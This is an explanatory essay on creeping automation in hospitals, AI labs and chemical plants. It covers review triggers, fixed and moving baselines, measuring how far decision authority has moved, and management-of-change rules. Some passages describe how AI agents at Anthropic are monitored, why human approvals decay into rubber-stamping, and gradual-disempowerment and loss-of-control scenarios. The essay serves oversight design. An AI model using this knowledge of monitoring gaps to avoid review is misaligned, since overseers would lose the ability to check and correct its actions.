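# Review triggers for creeping automation in high-consequence institutions

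## What is creeping automation, and why do ordinary approvals miss it?

Creeping automation is a series of individually minor additions of automation that together move decisions from people to machines. It can happen in any institution that adopts software piece by piece, but it matters most in hospitals, chemical plants, armed forces and government agencies, where a bad decision can injure people or deprive them of something they are owed. These institutions all have procedures for approving changes, in which someone proposes a modification, a committee or an engineer compares it with the present arrangement, and a responsible person signs. The procedures work for a new scanner or reactor but much less well for a long run of small software changes, because each approval covers a single change and nobody approves their combined effect. Process-safety engineers have traced accidents to the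 same pattern in physical plant, which they call creeping change.

One remedy is a review trigger, a condition set in advance that, once met, requires an institution to reassess a system. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026), a framework for the hospital use of AI-based heart tests, lists version changes, altered data feeds, new devices, shifts in the patient population and redesigned workflows as events that should prompt a proportionate reassessment. Each of these is a single event. A trigger for creeping automation would instead have to respond to cumulative delegation, the total decision authority that has passed to automated systems since the last full assessment.

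### Authority on paper and in practice

Decision authority is the power to settle what an institution does in a given case. Written rules assign formal authority, while real authority belongs to whoever determines the outcome in practice. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) provides the standard economic model of this distinction, in which a superior has the right to decide and a subordinate makes proposals. Each can put effort into learning what the options are worth; the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because choosing blind could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, although the rules give him none.

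If a superior manages to inform herself in nine cases out of ten and her subordinate always has a proposal ready, the subordinate has real authority over the other 10% of cases. If her workload grows until she can inform herself in only three cases out of ten, his share rises to 70%, even though no rule has changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and having several superiors among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. In their model, rubber-stamping is the sensible choice for a superior who has had no time to look into a case.

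Software fits the subordinate's role closely because it returns a proposal every time, which puts e near 1. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI decision-support system that supplies the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Unlike the subordinate in the model, software has no career to advance, but its recommendations can still be biased in ways that come from the supplier. Park compared a language model before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the business context gave a legitimate reason to. A hospital that buys such a system can rewrite its instructions to the model but cannot change the training.

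A human signature at the end of the process is therefore weak evidence of who decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human to an automated process is not enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that a substantive approval requires the person who signs to be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

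### Seven changes in an emergency department

Take an invented hospital. A patient who arrives at its emergency department sees a nurse, who reads the notes, examines the patient and assigns an urgency level, a step called triage. A second nurse checks the level, and staff then order tests. Over a couple of years the department makes seven changes:

1. An AI tool summarises each patient's notes.
2. The tool suggests an urgency score.
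3. The score appears on the screen before the nurse enters one.
4. The waiting list sorts by score by default.
5. Patients with low scores skip the second check.
6. The system orders standard tests unless someone cancels them within two minutes.
7. The hospital cuts nursing posts because workload has fallen.

The first change formally leaves every decision with the nurse. But a summary determines what she knows when she decides, so whoever controls what it shows can influence her decision without any right to approve it. The third change looks like a matter of screen layout, but it affects decisions through automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), an article on medical training, describes a supervision method that guards against this by having trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning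 before they see the AI's. The department has adopted the reverse order, with the AI's recommendation shown first.

With the sixth change, the software's output leads to action without any human act, and silence counts as consent. The seventh removes people who had time to check. It doesn't directly change any decision, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms it lowers E for all six earlier changes.

Some emergency departments already use software that recommends a triage category. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention to use AI-augmented triage systems* (2026) surveyed nurses at nine such departments in Shanghai. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied three American departments before and after they introduced a similar tool. Nurses kept the formal decision and could depart from the recommendation, but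 the share of visits they placed in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff. The study's economic model treats greater efficiency as an opportunity to spend less on contract labour and overtime where patient numbers stay flat.

This is far from proof that authority moved. The study is a before-and-after comparison, two of the institutions behind it are companies (Danaher and Radiometer), and the new sorting may well be better for patients, since low-urgency cases go to a faster stream. Still, the pattern of decisions shifted by more than eleven points while nurses kept the same formal right to decide. An approval process that tracked only who signs would have recorded no change.

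### The same 28 points, measured two ways

The invented hospital could require a full review whenever a change moves more than 5% of decisions from people to software. If each of the seven changes moves 4 percentage points, the software settles four more of every 100 decisions after each change. Whether the rule ever triggers a review depends on the baseline, the earlier state with which the hospital compares a change. A moving baseline moves forward with each accepted change, so the hospital compares the third change with the department as it stood after the second. A fixed baseline stays at the last full assessment.

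| After change | Total moved since the start | Gap from a moving baseline | Gap from a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8: review |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8: review |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | 8: review |
| 7 | 28 | 4 | 4 |

Under the moving baseline, the gap is 4 points at every change, and 28% of decisions move from people to automation without a review. Under the fixed baseline, the second change brings the gap to 8 points and triggers a review. If that review approves the change, the baseline resets to the new state, and the fourth and sixth changes trigger further reviews.

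With a threshold of T points and a moving baseline, n changes can total as much as n × T points without triggering a review. With a fixed baseline, the unreviewed total never exceeds T, however small the individual changes are. Twenty-eight changes of one point each would trigger the first review at the sixth change under a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline therefore also limits change splitting, the practice of dividing one large change into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. The emergency department did not intend to avoid review this way, but the moving baseline produced the same result.

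The rule's exact wording also matters. Suppose the threshold were 5% of the decisions *still made by people*. Before the seventh and last change, people make 76 of every 100 decisions. Automating 4 of those 76 is a 5.3% change, so even the moving baseline would trigger a review, though only at that last step.

Deciding what to count is harder than the 4-point figure suggests. If the hospital counts only formal authority, the summaries, the suggested score and the staff cuts count as zero. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a warning based on a total. It triggers when automated steps make up at least 80% of a process's working time, unless regulation requires a human somewhere in the process. This has the advantage of depending on the total rather than on the size or order of individual changes. But a step in which AI assists and a human decides counts as entirely human, so the first three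 changes in the emergency department would add nothing, and the 80% threshold is far above 28%.

Adding up the effects of separate changes may also understate their combined effect. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee a system by practising the work the system has taken over, so each round of delegation weakens the next round of oversight. If so, a nurse's check on the sixth change is less effective than the same check on the second.

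### How the total escapes notice

One way automation escapes review is through a series of changes that each fall below the approval threshold. Firms also face steady pressure to make the next change. Wolfe, Choe and Kidd (2025), in *The Architecture of AI Transformation*, describe this pressure in customer-service chatbots, which start by drafting replies for human agents, then handle whole categories of enquiry alone, and may eventually eliminate a tier of staff. Firms justify each step on grounds of efficiency, and they drift this way even when they set out to strengthen the human role.

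*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason why the pressure to automate grows. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the remaining human steps become the bottleneck. In a process of ten equal steps where automated steps take almost no time, automating the first step saves a tenth of the total time, while automating the ninth halves the time that remains.

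They study the use of AI agents for research inside the companies that build them, which is the clearest current case of gradual delegation. They divide the research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. People still made the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so a board that tracked only those approvals would have missed the change.

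Other changes escape approval because nobody recognizes them as changes, such as when a supplier updates its model or a manager alters a default. *The VIBE-HI framework* (2026), a paper on AI-written software in health care, reports that Epic, a large maker of hospital record systems, announced a tool in March 2026 that lets any member of a health system's staff configure AI agents without writing code. The paper also cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI and its origins. A hospital without an inventory has no baseline for identifying later changes.

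Habits shift without any technical change. According to The Decoder (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. When a nurse gradually stops reading the original notes behind a summary, nobody submits a change request that would trigger a review.

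Ordinary approvals also miss creeping automation because responsibility for the changes is divided. In the invented hospital, the IT department might install the summaries, a clinical committee approve the score, the supplier rearrange the screen, operations managers set the sorting order and the finance office cut the posts, with each reviewing only its own change. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 and that three-quarters reported several entities accountable for evaluating it. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the same data, noted that a quarter named four or more. Having several evaluators could mean closer scrutiny, and the figures cover the evaluation of models rather than the tracking of changes in who decides. Still, when responsibility is this divided, it is unlikely that one office tracks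 the combined effect of the changes by default.

### The larger worry, and the case for going gradually

Some researchers fear the same process across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call it gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose control without the sudden takeover described in most stories of AI catastrophe, or any coordinated bid for power by machines. Incremental improvement would be enough, because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Human influence over institutions would fade as they stopped needing people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

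*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair objection to a forecast about civilisation, but it barely applies to the problem inside a single institution, since the emergency department can reach 28% with tools already on sale.

A better objection is that trust ought to grow through gradual delegation. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (2026) describes how medical trainees progress from observing to working under direct supervision to practicing independently, and recommends the same progression for AI, one task at a time. Clinicians already seem to agree. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) wanted a system to prove itself "in our patients and in our hospital" before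 trusting it. People can also stay attentive while giving the machine more freedom. Digital Watch (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong.

Gradual delegation differs from creeping automation when somebody decides on each promotion using evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening a software agent's authority one class of action at a time, with a separate record of approvals, modifications and outcomes for each class. The team should decide beforehand how large a rise in failures would make the wider authority unacceptable. The book cautions against shortcuts such as one practitioner's suggestion to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, a figure with no measurement behind it. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests another reason for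 caution, since an overloaded reviewer would produce the same 95%. A fixed baseline still allows a system to earn wider authority, because the reviews at the second, fourth and sixth changes may well approve it.

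## How can an institution tell that decision authority has moved?

A fixed baseline only helps an institution that can measure how far it has moved since. The oldest instrument for this is a scale of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up while studying the remote control of underwater vehicles. It has ten levels, which later authors reworded slightly:

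| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it |
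| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person |

In the invented emergency department, the suggested urgency score is at level 4. The system that orders standard tests unless someone cancels them within two minutes is a clear case of level 6. Letting patients with low scores skip the second check is level 7 or higher, because it takes effect before any person acts. These are separate decisions, so the department as a whole has no level. It would have to rate each type of decision and record the ratings, for instance in an authority register, which lists who or what makes each decision and who approved that arrangement.

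Even for a single decision, one number hides a lot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level. For the emergency department the split looks like this:

| Function | Before the seven changes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Nurse reads the notes and examines the patient | AI summarises the notes; nurse examines the patient |
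| Analysing it | Nurse weighs the symptoms | Tool calculates a score |
| Choosing | Nurse sets the level, a second nurse checks it | Nurse sets the level after seeing the score; low scores skip the check |
| Acting | Staff order tests | System orders tests unless someone cancels |

A hospital that rated only the nurse's choice of urgency level would put it at level 4 after both the second change and the seventh. The four-part version also detects the summaries and the automatic orders. But its ratings don't change when the score moves to the top of the screen or when staff are cut, because they describe a system's design rather than the conditions in which people use it. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that such models may describe operators' real behaviour poorly.

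Levels are also only ranks. Nobody can say whether going from 4 to 6 hands over as much authority as going from 6 to 8, so an institution can't add levels up and compare the sum with a threshold. It can instead rate many small tasks and count how many are at each level. Epoch AI, a research group, has rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses the same kind of scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 groups. Claude then looked into how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

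The result depends heavily on which level one counts. In August, none of the company's work was at level 5, where the AI operates alone. The 26% that Claude "leads" was at level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a broad prompt and a person supervises. More than 90% had reached at least the lower grade of "collaboration". Having Claude grade its own share of the work is also an obvious weakness, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the index relies partly on those ratings.

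### Why real authority moves under unchanged rules

Levels of automation mostly capture formal arrangements, and real authority can move without them. In Aghion and Tirole's model an overloaded superior loses it, but so can one with plenty of time, because she chooses E, her chance of informing herself. She weighs the effort of looking into a case against what she gains by it. With e still the subordinate's chance of having a proposal, let B be the value to her of getting the option she likes best, and α the fraction of B she still gets when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

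E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Each unit increase in E therefore gives her a gain of (1 − αe) × B. With software, e is 1, so the gain is (1 − α) × B.

Suppose a nurse's own best choice is worth B to her, and the tool's recommendation is worth 80% of that on average. Checking is then worth 0.2B. If a new release raises the 80% to 95%, checking is worth 0.05B, a quarter as much. If the effort of each additional check is proportional to how much she already checks, she will check a quarter as often. A nurse who used to look into 20% of cases now looks into 5%, and the tool's real authority rises from 80% to 95% of cases.

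In this example the workload stayed the same, the system improved, and the nurse responded sensibly. The risk comes later, because she judges α from experience, mostly with ordinary patients. If an update makes the tool worse for some unusual group, she will have few chances to notice because she will still be checking only 5% of cases.

Aghion and Tirole give a reason to tolerate some loss of control over human subordinates. A subordinate whose boss often overrules him will put less work into finding good proposals. Checking software doesn't make it search less thoroughly, so the only remaining reason to limit checking is the time it takes the reviewer.

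Some of the authority may also end up with the supplier, whose training of the model a hospital can't change. Park tests how much room that leaves by giving a model a choice between two defensible options, then changing the circumstances so that there is a good case for the option it didn't recommend, and checking whether the recommendation flips. By Park's calculation, the shift needed to bring a model to even odds grows steeply with the strength of its starting preference. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions are, the shift is 0.51 if the model starts out favouring one option 90% of the time, and 1.61 if it starts at 99%. A hospital could run the same test on its own triage tool. If nothing the hospital writes in its instructions changes the recommendation, nurses who follow the tool are applying the supplier's priorities.

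### What the logs show, and what they leave out

An institution can measure real authority in several ways from the logs that most software keeps. The simplest measure is the share of cases completed without human action. A rise in that share is strong evidence that authority has moved, but a low share is only weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because a reflexive click counts as human action.

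The share can also change while the division of authority stays the same. If the emergency department sees more sprained ankles one winter, more patients will take the automatic route under the same rules. An institution should compare similar cases, for example by tracking the share separately for each urgency level.

An average rate of human involvement can hide lower rates in the cases that matter most. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers nearly a million randomly chosen "tool calls", single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by software agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but the figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and only 67% for highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic can't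 see what its customers do with an agent's output, so people may have checked some of the apparently unsupervised actions later.

An override rate that covers only the cases that reached a reviewer misses errors in the cases that didn't. Patients who skip the second check, for example, can't add to the second nurse's overrides, however wrong their scores are. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a similar problem in a healthcare practice's platform, which a woman with no formal software training built and ran using AI agents. One of the platform's reports calculated a pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so it left out any check that failed to run. Some of the backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened without confirming that a usable backup existed.

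Time per case is easy to record, but it is useful mainly when reviews are very short. If a patient's notes take ninety seconds to read and the median review lasts six seconds, most reviewers aren't reading the notes. A long review doesn't show that the nurse read them, since a file can stay open while the nurse deals with someone else. Staff who learn that managers track review times can also leave files open on purpose. Even a short review can reflect the nurse's own judgement, because an experienced nurse may recognise a minor injury in a few seconds without the tool.

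An institution can check the tool's settings, without any statistics, to see whether the machine's answer appears first. But the setting shows only that influence is possible. To measure the influence, the hospital could hide the score for a random sample of patients until the nurse has entered her own level, then reveal it and let her change her answer. If the nurse and the tool differ in 20 of 100 such cases, and she switches to the tool's answer in 15, her final decisions agree with the tool in 95 cases. The final decisions alone would look the same if she had reached the tool's answer independently all 95 times. The switches may all be improvements, so the hospital also has to find out whether the nurse or the tool was right in the 20 disputed cases. The nurse also may not take her first answer seriously if she knows she can change it.

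Finally, an institution can ask whether staff could still do the work without the system. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents helped people finish an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. When the participants later had to extend the work without the agent, most of the early advantage disappeared. A hospital could test this by turning off its triage tool for a shift. A good result would be partly misleading if the shift's senior nurses had trained before the tool arrived, because they would be using skills that newer colleagues never developed. A planned drill on a quiet morning is also weak evidence of how staff would handle an unplanned failure on a Saturday night.

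### Telling a good system from an inattentive reviewer

The override rate, the share of recommendations that the responsible person rejects or alters, is ambiguous, though it is tempting to rely on. Suppose a fraction p of the machine's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer overrides a fraction c of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The override rate is then p × c, so departments with very different values of p and c can have the same rate.

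| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good system, alert reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 18% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 82 |

Both departments report an override rate of 1.8%, but one lets through forty-one times as many errors as the other. Tracking the rate over time doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a falling rate could mean that the software has improved, that the staff have stopped checking, or both, as in the nurse's response to the better release.

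Seeded test cases can separate the system's error rate, p, from the reviewer's catch rate, c. Each case contains a known error and goes through the normal workflow. The share of these errors that the reviewer catches measures c, and dividing the override rate by c estimates p. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study applied the same idea to her automated checks. She said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and deliberately recreated failures to see whether the checks would catch them.

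The practical difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose a hospital finds that its nurses catch 90% of seeded errors at the last full assessment, and it wants to know later if the rate has fallen to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of seeded errors needed in each period:

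n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)²

The 0.8 is the average of the two catch rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is 61.6, so the hospital needs about 62 seeded errors in each period. On average, its nurses would catch 56 of them at the old rate and 43 at the lower one. If seeded errors make up 1% of the workflow, the hospital needs 6,200 cases to include 62. A busy department as a whole can manage that many, but it is far too many for judging each nurse separately.

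Smaller declines take far more seeded errors to detect. Telling a 90% catch rate from 80% takes about 199 per period, and telling 90% from 86% takes more than a thousand. A moving baseline can therefore hide a gradual decline. If the catch rate slips by four points a quarter, it falls from 90% to 70% in five quarters. A hospital that seeds 62 errors a quarter and compares each quarter only with the one before will probably miss each decline. If it compares each quarter with the last full assessment instead, it has a fair chance of noticing by the fifth.

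The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Absurd mistakes, such as a newborn with an adult's heart attack, would make the reviewers look better than they are. And the hospital needs a way to stop a seeded case before it affects a patient.

### What happens when people approve things all day

The best recent figures on human sign-off come from programmers who use Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but users could let it run without asking. In Anthropic's February study, newcomers used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9%.

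Interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance, although Anthropic may well be right to take the extra ones as a sign of active monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user who stops an agent for being slow isn't necessarily catching dangerous behavior.

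The study also shows authority moving without a new product. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, rising smoothly across model releases. Better models alone would be expected to produce a jump at each launch, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. An institution that reassesses only when a new version arrives would miss changes that happen between releases.

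None of this tests whether the approvals were an effective check, but Anthropic tested that later in the year. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) documents a case of sign-off that had become nearly automatic. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though that figure is ambiguous on its own because most commands are harmless. So the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

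A catch rate of 13.6% would need a very large correction before anyone would accept it from a safety check, though there are reasons to discount these numbers. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change that removes the prompts. Some of the decline within sessions may reflect which testers were still clicking at the fiftieth prompt, rather than fatigue. I would expect a triage nurse to do better, because she has a patient in front of her and a licence to protect.

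The form of the request also seems to matter. Users rejected 39% of plans when the agent asked them to approve a plan rather than a single command. Plans are partly a matter of taste, so people have more to object to. Still, people seem to examine a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones, which would favour asking the nurse about fewer things.

Anthropic responded by changing the default. From 14 August, an automated check replaces the permission prompts in new sessions on several of its plans, although the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This takes most actions past level 5 on the ten-level scale. The formal change came after decision authority had already moved in practice. A seeded test can reveal that a human check has stopped working, but the institution still has to choose whether to repair the check or remove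 it.

### How fast the measurements go out of date

The faster machines take on more of the work, the more often an institution needs to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's own fast-moving workplace. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October, the share of assigned research tasks its agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

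That is about 3.3 percentage points a month for the shorter tasks. If authority moved at the same rate, the shift would pass the emergency department's 5-point threshold in under seven weeks, and an annual review would come after a shift of nearly 40 points. This is an upper-end comparison, because an AI company has strong reasons to delegate quickly and a hospital can decline to hand over work that a machine could do.

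OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so some of the rise could come from better choices about what to delegate, just as a run of sprained ankles would raise the hospital's automatic share. Success also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An institution that relied on the average would underestimate the agents at monitoring training runs and greatly overestimate them at writing that code.

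The same report from The Rundown AI puts daily agent activity at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, eleven times the earlier level. That is about 46 hours of machine work a day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising could give each of those hours about ten and a half minutes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the maximum possible E falls as the agents' output grows.

Anthropic's monitoring has the same limit. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which an automated system had blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. Because people see so few cases, an override rate would mostly reflect how the software selects those cases. To learn what the software misses, Anthropic would have to seed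 errors among the transcripts that nobody was going to read.

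## How do chemical plants and oil platforms control change, and what slips past?

Measuring a shift in authority achieves little unless somebody then has to act on it. Hazardous chemical plants have long used management of change (MOC), a procedure for reviewing and authorising a modification before making it. Engineers usually trace MOC to an explosion in England in 1974.

The Nypro works at Flixborough made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a series of six reactors. That spring, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor and removed it. To keep the plant running, they joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe that had flexible bellows at both ends and bends because the reactors stood at different heights. Its designers drew it in chalk on the workshop floor and didn't calculate the forces that pressure would put on it. The works engineer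 had left and the company hadn't replaced him. The pipe held for about two months, then gave way on 1 June, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. The official inquiry concluded that the modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. The staff had been dealing with a leak, and they treated the pipe as a plumbing job rather than a change to the plant's design.

### The American rule, step by step

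In the United States, management of change (MOC) became a federal requirement in 1992 as part of *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, a standard from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. The standard covers processes that involve at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and most that involve 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. The current text, published in the government's online eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process.

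Unlike the 5% rule in the invented hospital, the requirement has no minimum size, so dividing a project into small pieces doesn't exempt any of them. But size does affect how much scrutiny a change gets. A non-binding appendix suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough where the impact is minor and well understood. For a complex design change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety.

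The one exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can swap a worn-out pump for another that meets the same specification without a review. The appendix gives replacing a steel valve with a brass one as an example of a subtle change. The exemption works only if the specification is complete. If the engineers who wrote it forgot to name the metal, the brass valve would satisfy it too and skip review.

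Suppose a plant's software recommends a cooling setting, which an operator then enters, and the managers want the software to apply the setting itself. Before the switch, the procedure has to address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last (with an end date if it is a trial), and who must authorise it. The engineers would have to explain why they expect the software to choose good settings and work out what happens when it doesn't. The plant must train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects before the altered process starts up. It must also correct any technical documents or procedures that the change makes out of date.

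Part of the standard works like a small authority register. Operating procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. To give that decision to software, a plant would have to change the procedures, which would bring the transfer under MOC. But if operators keep the formal responsibility and wait for instructions on the screen, the procedures remain accurate and no review follows.

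The rule also covers software. The appendix counts "computer program revisions" as equipment changes, along with changes to alarms and to interlocks, the devices that block an unsafe action. It also covers temporary changes and recommends time limits for them, because they tend to become permanent without control. Operators can adjust pressure, temperature and flow within the process's established limits without a review, but anything outside those limits needs one.

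### The backstops

MOC depends on someone noticing that a change is a change. The same standard has several other checks that don't rely on this to the same extent:

| When | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Before restarting a modified unit, if the change altered its technical safety information | Confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place, that staff have finished their training and that the change met the MOC requirements |
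| Every year | Certify that operating procedures are current and accurate |
| At least every three years | Evaluate compliance with the standard in an audit |
| At least every five years | Update and revalidate the process hazard analysis |

In a process hazard analysis, a team looks for ways a process could go wrong and examines what would happen if the safeguards failed. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team considers deviations such as too much pressure or no flow in each section of a plant. The team must include someone with experience of the particular process, and the analysis must cover human factors as well as equipment.

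The five-year revalidation is the best defence against accumulated change. It is meant to make the analysis match the current process, so a hundred small changes count even if each was approved separately. In the hospital's terms, it uses a fixed baseline, but a timer triggers the review instead of a threshold. The timer is also its weakness. Nothing in the standard brings the date forward, so a plant that makes a hundred changes in the first year can wait another four before anyone has to look at them together.

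How well revalidation works also depends on the method. A team may start from the old study and add the changes on file, which would miss any that were never recorded. According to the appendix, a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss recent changes in one that has changed a lot. Employers must keep their hazard analyses for the life of the process, so a team could compare today's plant with the original one, though the standard doesn't require it.

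An audit is a weaker protection because it mainly tests whether the plant follows its procedures, so a plant with a hundred correctly approved changes could pass.

OSHA hasn't strengthened any of this lately. As of August 2026, the eCFR listed no amendment to the standard since April 2019. In 2013 the president ordered OSHA to look at modernising it, and OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* describes research and analysis of comments as still under way. The federal regulatory agenda, released on 3 July according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), still lists the project as a long-term action. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026) explains that OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on projects in that category within twelve months.

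The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel accident-prevention rule, modelled partly on OSHA's. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to realign the two and remove requirements it considers duplicative or unnecessary. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in *RMP Rulemaking Redux* that the agency planned to issue a final version in late 2026.

### When the change is to people's jobs

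A transfer of decision authority resembles a reorganisation more than a new valve, and the American rule is vague about reorganisations. Its paragraph on MOC doesn't mention staffing or responsibilities. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that OSHA cover organisational changes explicitly. OSHA replied that the standard already covered them where they affected chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, and promised guidance for its inspectors. Richard Fairfax, then OSHA's director of enforcement, provided that guidance in a memo, *Management of Organizational Change* (2009). He explained how MOC applies to changes in organisation, staffing and policy, and stressed that he was adding no new types of change to the rule. The CSB considered a memo much less permanent than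 an amendment to the rule.

Many kinds of organisational change may need a review. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a law firm's summary, includes mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget changes. *MOC System Design*, training material on an OSHA website, gives more everyday examples, such as having fewer operators on a shift, switching maintenance contractors or rotating plant managers. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Change* (2024), detailed guidance from a California county, provides a process and checklists for assessing such changes.

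British guidance is more direct. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace-safety regulator, says that organisational changes, including those to roles and responsibilities, structure and staffing levels, can affect major hazards. It says companies often control these changes less thoroughly than changes to plant because they understand the effects less well and lack a robust, generally accepted method. It cites a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works, which killed five people. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* recommends considering a review by independent experts and adds that even an apparently static organisation can change, for example as its workforce ages.

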